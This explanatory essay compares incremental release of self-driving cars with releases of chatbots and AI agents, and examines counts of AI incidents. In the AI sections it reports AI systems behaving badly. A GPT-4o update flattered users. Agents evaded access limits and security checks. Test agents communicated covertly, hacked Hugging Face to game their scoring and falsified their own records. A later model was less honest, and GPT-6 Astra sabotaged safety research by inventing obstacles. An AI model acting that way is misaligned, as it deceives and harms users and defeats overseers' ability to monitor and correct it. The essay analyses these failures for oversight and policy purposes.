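Milder crashes are an uncertain guide to deaths because Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Human drivers have about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. At that ratio, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but three were. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers'. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports to the US regulator. This comparison works without mileage data, but it can't show whether crashes have become rarer overall.

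Waymo's totals also pool every version of its software, since splitting the totals by version would leave too few crashes to compare. More than a third of the miles come from the first half of 2026, so a bad version that ran for a few weeks could go unnoticed in the average. The comparison leaves out freeways, and it doesn't count cases where a car endangers people without hitting anything.

### School buses and closed lanes

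In September 2025 Waymo updated the software in most of its fleet, changing how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dates the first known case to 22 September.

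Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. It reported no collisions. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 school bus safety violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing.

Most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had finished the repair, and in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the repair had worked. One case suggests why it may not have been enough. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped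 Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The new software could not prevent this, because the mistake was human. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, though schools were closed for part of that time.

Six times in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed freeway ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its procedures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated its software and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

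*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Two days later, California banned Waymo from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department told KQED that the latest incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrections (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere and recalled all 4,488 cars, though it did not yet have a software fix.

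These failures were small and visible, and they recurred after Waymo thought it had fixed them. California stopped the freeway driving before anyone was hurt, whereas the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash. Leaving freeways was also an easy remedy, since the cars could keep driving on ordinary streets.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up.

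The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 robotaxi stoppages. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis blocked others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order.

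A simple queue shows how this can happen even when every car behaves normally. Suppose remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute. If requests rise from 10 a minute to 20, hardly anyone waits. If they rise to 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after an hour a car that requests help has 1,200 requests ahead of it and waits half an hour. Tripling requests from 20 to 60 does far more damage than doubling them from 10 to 20, so the harm accelerates as requests increase.

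More ordinary driving would not have revealed the problem, because traffic lights usually fail one at a time, and each car that got through a dark junction made the system look more reliable. Waymo has said it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its rollout. They were sensible for a few cars but created a bottleneck for a large fleet. Waymo could have looked for this fault before the power cut by simulating hundreds of cars asking for help within the same hour.

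During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then updated the fleet so that cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). This should cause fewer stalls, but cars that ask for help less often may make more mistakes on their own. In *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could also damage the mobile network and leave cars unable to reach anyone.

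### Cruise's withdrawal

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, also started with a few cars at quiet times of day. In August 2023, California told Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. On 2 October, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

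Cruise later estimated that a similar collision would happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver, so the chance of seeing no such collision in that distance was between 61 and 95 per cent. A good record was therefore almost no evidence against this fault. Engineers might have found it by asking what each manoeuvre would do if someone were under the car.

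California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Regulators said Cruise had not properly told them about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

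Waymo ran different software and kept operating, so other companies could learn from the crash, as airlines do, but only once regulators had the full account. A company with one fleet and one permit has a strong motive to understate a serious failure when others most need the details.

### Tesla's wider release

Waymo deployed a few thousand fully self-driving cars in areas it had prepared for. Tesla offered partial automation in millions of cars, on almost any road, and made the owners responsible for supervising it. Tesla did release its more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, in stages, from a small group of customers in October 2020 to about 400,000 people in North America by early 2023.

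Tesla's staged releases sometimes worked well. In October 2021 an update made some cars brake when nothing was in the way. Tesla noticed the problem within about a day, when fewer than 12,000 cars had the update, and nearly all of them had a corrected version within a week.

Drivers who stopped paying attention were a harder problem. In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's older system, drove under a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla driver. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended limiting such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry in Florida, also killing the Tesla driver, and the board listed Tesla's failure to impose those limits among the causes.

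NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021 after Teslas repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars and sent them software with stronger warnings. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It immediately began investigating whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued and owners could decline or reverse part of the remedy. In October 2025 it opened another investigation into reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

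People can become worse at supervising a system as it improves. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and its driver misses one error in 1,000. An error then goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. If the car improves to one error every 1,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses one in 50, an error goes uncorrected every 50,000 miles. That is twice as often as before, even though the car makes one-tenth as many errors.

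Nobody can say from public data whether this has happened overall. Tesla publishes crash rates, but they combine the software's performance with the driver's and lack the adjustments for location and road type that Waymo makes.

### One fleet, one set of faults

| Failure | Was it survivable? | How soon did people see it? | Did the fix reach the whole fleet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's pedestrian collision | For the victim, with severe injuries, but not for the business | At once, though regulators lacked the full account | Yes, after the cars had stopped driving |
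| Waymo and school buses | Yes | About a week after wide release | Yes, in 12 days, but violations continued |
| Waymo in closed freeway lanes | Yes | Within days | Yes, but it didn't work, so Waymo left freeways |
| Waymo in the power cut | Yes, despite blocked emergency services | Within hours | Waymo sent one, but only another large outage would test it |
| Tesla's inattentive drivers | Not for those who died | By 2016 | Only in 2023, and partly optional |

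A human driver who learns to wait for school buses protects the children on one route, while Waymo can change thousands of cars in two weeks. But the same system of updates also delivered the school-bus fault. In December 2023, two Waymos in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes because both cars made the same wrong prediction about where it would go. Two human drivers might also have made that mistake, but it would have been less certain that both would.

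A larger fleet finds faults sooner but has more incidents before a repair is finished. Suppose a fault causes one incident per million miles. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week, so it would have about 32 incidents in the eight weeks between the first school-bus case and the end of the repair. Claims Journal mentions reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 cars. A fleet of that size would have more than 140 incidents in eight weeks, and Waymo would have to finish the repair more than four times as fast to keep the total at about 32.

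The benefits also grow with the fleet. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. A single shared failure would cancel that out if it made nearly one in five of Waymo's present cars injure someone. In a fleet of 20,000, about one in 25 would be enough, but that fleet would also avoid another 841 injury crashes roughly every 15 weeks if Waymo's safety record held. Waymo cites a model from the research organisation RAND in which releasing self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones.

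The many injuries the car already prevents are a strong reason to release it, even if the company learns nothing from its failures. They are a weaker reason to put every car on the same software at the same time. Waymo could keep some of its cars on the previous version for a few weeks, so the city would still have working cars if the new version failed, though this would delay some fixes.

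## Releases of chatbots and AI agents since 2019

Nobody measures chatbots the way US regulators measure self-driving cars. There is no count of conversations to compare with a count of injuries, and most of what chatbots do has no human baseline. The evidence is a small number of cases, reported mostly by the companies involved. Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI, but that doesn't show that its rivals had fewer.

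### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, and published only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news and spam in bulk. The second version came out in May, the third in August and the full model in November. Each had two to three times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as the one before.

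OpenAI and its partners used the intervals between releases for research. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the second version's writing at 6.07 out of 10, the third's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91, so the last step added very little. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse when it published the full model.

These steps were unusually easy to measure because all four versions existed before OpenAI released any of them. But the company could not take a version back, since anyone could keep a copy of the published weights. It also had limited control over the timetable. In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI published the full model, two recent graduates of Brown University released a replica they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

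Nine months with little sign of GPT-2 misuse were weak evidence about the danger OpenAI feared, because propagandists who used the model well would have left few traces. For most of that time, they also had only the weaker versions.

### The flattering update of April 2025

ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so the company can replace the model behind it. By April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model at the time, as one of a series of adjustments to its personality and helpfulness. The updated version was sycophantic. It praised poor ideas and encouraged people's anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

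OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable results. By Sunday, user reports had made the problem obvious. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

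OpenAI's early explanation was that it had combined several changes, each of which looked like an improvement on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's measurements consisted largely of users' enthusiasm, and the sceptical testers were right. In Microsoft's test of a new view in Word, by contrast, measurements showed that volunteers had been too enthusiastic.

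OpenAI could restore the old model but couldn't undo whatever people had done on the withdrawn model's advice, and nobody knows how much that was. It built tests for sycophancy and decided that bad behaviour could block a model's release even if its other test results were good. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave sycophantic replies in under 6 per cent of its targeted tests, down from 14.5 per cent.

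GPT-5 also replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and so many users objected that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. People had wanted a bad update withdrawn in April, but by August some of them were so attached to GPT-4o that OpenAI found it hard to retire.

### A model that kept trying

By 2026 the leading companies were building agents that could work on one task for hours or days. OpenAI gave one such model to a limited number of staff and monitored it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's earlier tests had not caught.

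In one case OpenAI asked the model to find a faster way to train a small language model and to report the results only on an internal messaging channel. The model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to post results on a public website, and spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up at such restrictions. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak did no obvious harm, but OpenAI couldn't have taken back a password or a dangerous recipe leaked the same way.

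In another case, the model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together got past a security check. The text it generated openly described this as its aim. OpenAI's controls mostly judged one action at a time, so they could miss the combined effect of several actions.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on one machine. The damage might have been slight, but it was avoided only because the command happened to time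 out before it ran.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This episode is close to what defenders of incremental release have in mind, because few people had the model, its use was monitored, the harm was small, and the developer changed both the model and its controls. However, it is evidence about limited internal use, since the lesson did not come from a public release.

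### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The day before, it had noticed suspicious activity by agents in another part of the company, where the new safeguards did not apply.

Those agents were taking a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and many of those agents looked for ways to cheat.

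According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They were trying to defeat a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never put in place.

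Redwood Research, a safety organisation that took part in the investigation, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the rest came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A policy that controls only public releases would not have covered that model.

There were several warnings. According to OpenAI, the agents first messaged each other in May, during training. On 26 May an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June responders traced an alert from a monitoring tool to a test of the same kind. The staff on duty advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way to communicate, and between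 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

The June alert came two weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI acknowledges that the incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' communication at that time. The company fixed specific flaws but restarted a test that gave the agents the same reasons to cheat. Engineers likewise made dozens of changes after the first Comet crash without knowing its cause.

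Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company did not yet know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, writes instead that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face informed it several weeks later. That timing can't be right, because OpenAI disclosed the incident eight days after the intrusion ended. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, which was running the agents.

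Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It found no sign of tampering with its public models and data. The agents had downloaded four private code repositories, but they were trying to get a better test score, so the intrusion was easier to recover from than a criminal attack would have been.

Safeguards on other AI products made the repair harder. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the material, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. Rules that are sensible for each product can leave a defender without help it urgently needs.

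Learning from the incident was also difficult. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but these were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had successfully falsified part of their own record, though only on a small scale.

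A trial with a few agents might not have revealed the danger. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 starts a message board that others join. A test with 100 agents has a 1 per cent chance of including such an agent, while a test with 30,000 has a 95 per cent chance. A larger test also has more agents who can join, so the failure is both more likely and worse. Because the agents shared tools, thousands of tests that were supposed to be separate failed together.

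### GPT-6 Astra and the version that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without someone guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections before the release. Gonzales's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor.

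Two weeks later, the company disclosed six more incidents involving models under development. According to Wheatley, agents had invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models the following week. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, links the pause to disclosures that agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by visiting government websites without authorisation.

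On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests the model was more persistent than GPT-6 Astra, but worse at staying within what users had authorised and at reporting accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Reports differ on whether OpenAI cancelled the model or only delayed it. By December OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

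This was the least harmful failure, because the company found it before any customer had the model. OpenAI also compared specific behaviours in the new and old versions and refused to accept a decline. If regulators had treated metal hips the same way, small losses of quality could not have accumulated from one generation to the next.

A new agent that makes errors at the same rate as the previous version may still do more harm if people use it more or give it more permissions. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority once in every 1,000 tasks. Its successor does so equally often, but is good enough that people give it ten times as many tasks and access to more valuable accounts. There will be ten times as many incidents, and each can do more damage.

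Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the halt. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily remove the cause. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said that tests of single agents can't always predict how a group of them will behave. He added that the public information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

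### Worse work on safety research

On 4 November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, which had been public for two months, did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16 per cent when they were described as research to make AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The lower rate was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company did not find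 the exact cause.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and people would have trouble seeing it in ordinary results. By the formula Microsoft uses for Office trials, reliably distinguishing a rate of 10 per cent from one of 16 per cent takes about 500 graded items in each group, and more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A researcher who gives an agent five hard problems and sees four failures will probably attribute them to the difficulty of the problems.

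This kind of fault is especially hard to handle under a policy of learning from each release. A company that uses AI to look for faults in AI may find fewer of them because the AI is doing the work worse, and the shorter list will look like progress. How much this matters depends on how much of the safety work the model does and how carefully people check it. OpenAI's staff did notice the fault, so the policy was still working. But they couldn't have learned about it from GPT-5.6 Sol, however long that model ran without problems, because it didn't have the fault.

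### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic delayed new models at the end of November without having found a particular fault. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), it also put off pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision, whereas *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes OpenAI's September delay to an internal model that had gained unauthorised access to the internet.

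Anthropic planned to use the time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Such a delay can improve the methods and defences a company uses for its next model, but the company can't find that model's faults before the model exists.

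Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research continued during the pause and would let the company make up some, "but far from all", of the lost time. The pause illustrates part of the overhang argument because the next model may be a somewhat bigger step than it would have been in November.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, but one day's trading is poor evidence of what a longer pause would cost.

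### Who found the faults

| Case | Size of the step | Who found the fault | How long it took | Could it be undone? | What changed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Small, and measured beforehand | Nobody reported serious misuse | Nine months of staged release | No, the weights were public | OpenAI published the full model |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Slight in capability, large in behaviour | Users, after some testers had doubts | Two days, then two more to withdraw it | The update, but not its effects on people | New tests, and behaviour could block a release |
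| Long-running model, by July 2026 | Much more persistent, but with few users | OpenAI, by monitoring internal use | During the limited trial | Mostly, apart from a public post | New tests, training and monitoring |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | No release, but tens of thousands of agents | Hugging Face, after OpenAI misjudged earlier alerts | Days for Hugging Face, six days after it ended for OpenAI | Mostly, by rebuilding systems | OpenAI planned tighter containment and closer monitoring |
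| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More persistent, less honest | OpenAI's internal tests | Before release | Yes | OpenAI withheld it |
| GPT-6 Astra on safety research | Large | OpenAI's staff | Made public two months after release | Not the work already affected | OpenAI published its findings, without an exact cause |
| Anthropic's pause, November 2026 | None | No specific fault | Does not apply | Yes, training can resume | Staff moved to safety and security |

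Five of these cases involved a definite fault, and tests before release caught only one, the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra. That supports OpenAI's view that use reveals faults that tests miss. But the proportion is probably misleading, because a fault that testers find and fix before release rarely becomes a news story.

Of the other four faults, only the flattery in GPT-4o came to light through public use. Staff could see the long-running model's behaviour and the poor safety research from inside the company, and the Hugging Face intrusion began in a test. Real use was informative, but it often didn't have to be public. Use by ordinary customers is more likely to matter for faults that depend on how people react, such as flattery, or on what they ask for, as OpenAI found with GPT-3.

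Companies also found it much easier to withdraw a model than to undo its effects. OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o update in a day, but its rivals still had the published training method. As agents do more of their work outside chat windows, switching off the model will undo less of the harm.

### Are successive versions small steps?

Trager's condition for iterative deployment was frequent releases with minor changes between them. OpenAI's releases in 2026 were frequent. GPT-5.6 reached its first customers in June, GPT-6 Astra followed at the start of September, and OpenAI planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October.

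The changes were not always minor. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap". Brockman has commercial reasons to say this, but independent evidence supports his claim for at least one ability.

In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results from its hardest simulated company network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised the network. GPT-6 Astra compromised it without help in every run it completed, and so did GPT-6.2 Astra, at a median cost of $168.

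Chance is unlikely to explain results this far apart. Even if the institute had run each model only ten times, ten failures would rule out a true success rate above about 26 per cent for the first model, and ten successes would rule out one below about 74 per cent for the second, each with 95 per cent confidence.

The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the newer models extra access at the start. If GPT-5.6 Sol didn't have the same access, some of the gap comes from the error. But the improvement was real, because the newer models did original security research on a hardened network that had no deliberately planted way in.

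The result is compatible with steady underlying progress. In the 20-step attack, a modest gain at each step turned almost certain failure into likely success, and the same may have happened here. That steadiness is little help to a company defending its network, because the attack failed with one version and worked with the other. While it was failing, defenders got no practice in stopping an attack that works.

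OpenAI's own tests showed before release that GPT-6 Astra was a large advance in cybersecurity, and the company prepared for it. The change in its behaviour was harder to see. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, before it published its findings about GPT-6 Astra's safety research in November. Even routine measurements took time to get right. OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly.

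A developer that wants to keep steps small could compare each new version's behavior and performance on the hardest tasks with the last version's, then delay or restrict any version that changes too much on either. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the comparison covers only what the tests measure. In April 2025, OpenAI could have run the old and new GPT-4o through all its standard tests and still approved the update, because none of them specifically measured flattery.

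## What counts of AI incidents show

Most of the well-documented failures of chatbots and agents are cases that one company chose to disclose. Several organisations try to collect reports of failures from every developer, and some of their counts are rising fast. Both sides of the dispute over incremental release can cite the rise, because it could mean that small faults are being discovered or that AI is doing more damage.

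### What each collection counts

*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* describes the database's aim as indexing "harms or near harms". The editors gather reports, many of them from the news, and give each incident a number. The newest entry in mid-September 2026 was number 1697.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that editors added 148 entries between May and July 2026, but many of the incidents happened earlier. Of the first 100 entries, only 28 have recorded incident dates in those months, and one dates from 2020. At least 15 entries concern Kosovo, because fake videos around an election there led Atherton to search the local press for older cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

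An entry can also cover an incident of almost any size. An AI name-reader that skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona is one entry. So is Google's earthquake alert system, which reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey in 2023. Another single entry covers the Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes in Arizona and California, though at least 13 cars did so in April and May.

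The database grew by about 11 entries a week from May to July and at about the same rate over the next seven weeks. A rate that steady may depend more on how fast the editors can work than on how AI is behaving.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that draws on news stories and uses AI to label them. An event is an incident if harm has happened and a hazard if harm is plausible. One hazard entry covers general concerns about future job losses and inequality. Another covers AI-powered attacks on India's financial sector, even though its summary describes an increase in fraud that had already happened. A single entry can also represent many incidents. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is based on a news story about another organisation's count of more than 300 incidents.

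The other organisation was the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs with money from the UK AI Security Institute. Its researchers search X for incidents rather than relying on journalists to report them. They look for posts in which people share evidence of an AI system scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its user or developer doesn't want. They also count related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an order.

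For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected about 3.4 million posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded nearly 95 per cent of them. A stronger model rated the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5, the level at which the evidence is clear and an innocent explanation is less likely. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

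Two human reviewers also scored 52 posts, and the model agreed with their joint verdict slightly better than they agreed with each other. This agreement is reassuring about borderline scores but not about rare mistakes. If the model wrongly passed one harmless post in 400, about half of the 895 would be errors, and a test on 52 posts would probably not reveal the problem.

The method also misses many incidents, because it counts one only if someone notices the behaviour, recognises it as odd and posts about it on X. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases. Many other professionals can't share their work, and people who believe an AI's lie don't know there is anything to report. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on using public sources to detect loss of control, likewise finds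 that the approach has "real utility, but also real limits".

The collections overlap very little. Only 11 of the AI Incident Database's 148 new entries fall under agents and cybersecurity, while the Observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July. Both apparently include a case in which an agent kept deleting a user's emails after she told it to stop. The incident happened in February, but the database's editors added it only between May and July.

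### Was July a record?

The Observatory counted 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, a rise of 94 per cent that made headlines around the world. July mostly made up for a quiet June, according to the daily averages in IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Incidents reached an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March, then averaged 5.3 in June and 9.9 in July. The 30 days to 7 August set a record of 11.3 a day, but that was only 8 per cent above the March peak. By 9 August the Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents.

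Incidents rose much more over the previous winter. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 in their first month and 319 in their last, 4.9 times as many. The number of posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold, so more posting explains only part of the rise. The share of those posts that counted as incidents nearly tripled.

Several things could explain that second increase. Companies released several more capable agents that winter, and more people gave them access to their files and accounts. Users may also have learned to include better evidence in their posts, which would raise the posts' scores even if the AI behaved the same way. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention these possibilities alongside a greater tendency of AI systems to scheme, and acknowledge that they can't separate the effects. To do so, they would need to know how often AI systems could have misbehaved but didn't.

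### What companies find in their own records

OpenAI disclosed six incidents on 16 September 2026, along with a new framework for reporting misalignment, according to Wheatley. Ten days later, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of problematic actions by models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, quotes the report's warning that the problem is "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". Some of the incidents involved government sites, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026).

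The counts of six and tens of thousands measure different things. About 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. A database would list that as one incident, while a company searching its logs might list 700 or more. A company may also investigate many actions that turn out to be harmless. Even so, the gap is so wide that public collections probably hold only a tiny fraction of what developers could find.

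Some of the recent increase comes from people looking harder. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden jump in late summer, although some of the behaviour had happened earlier.

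### Why a rising count fits both claims

The number of incidents in a collection depends on how often people use AI, how often it goes wrong, how often someone notices, and how often that person reports it. The invented figures below start with 100 reported incidents and show five ways for the count to double:

| What changed | Tasks given to AI | Incidents per 1,000 tasks | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Actual incidents | Count |
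|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10,000 | 100 |
| More use | 20 million | 1 | 10% | 10% | 20,000 | 200 |
| Worse systems | 10 million | 2 | 10% | 10% | 20,000 | 200 |
| Better detection | 10 million | 1 | 20% | 10% | 10,000 | 200 |
| More reporting | 10 million | 1 | 10% | 20% | 10,000 | 200 |
| Safer systems, much more use | 40 million | 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 20,000 | 200 |

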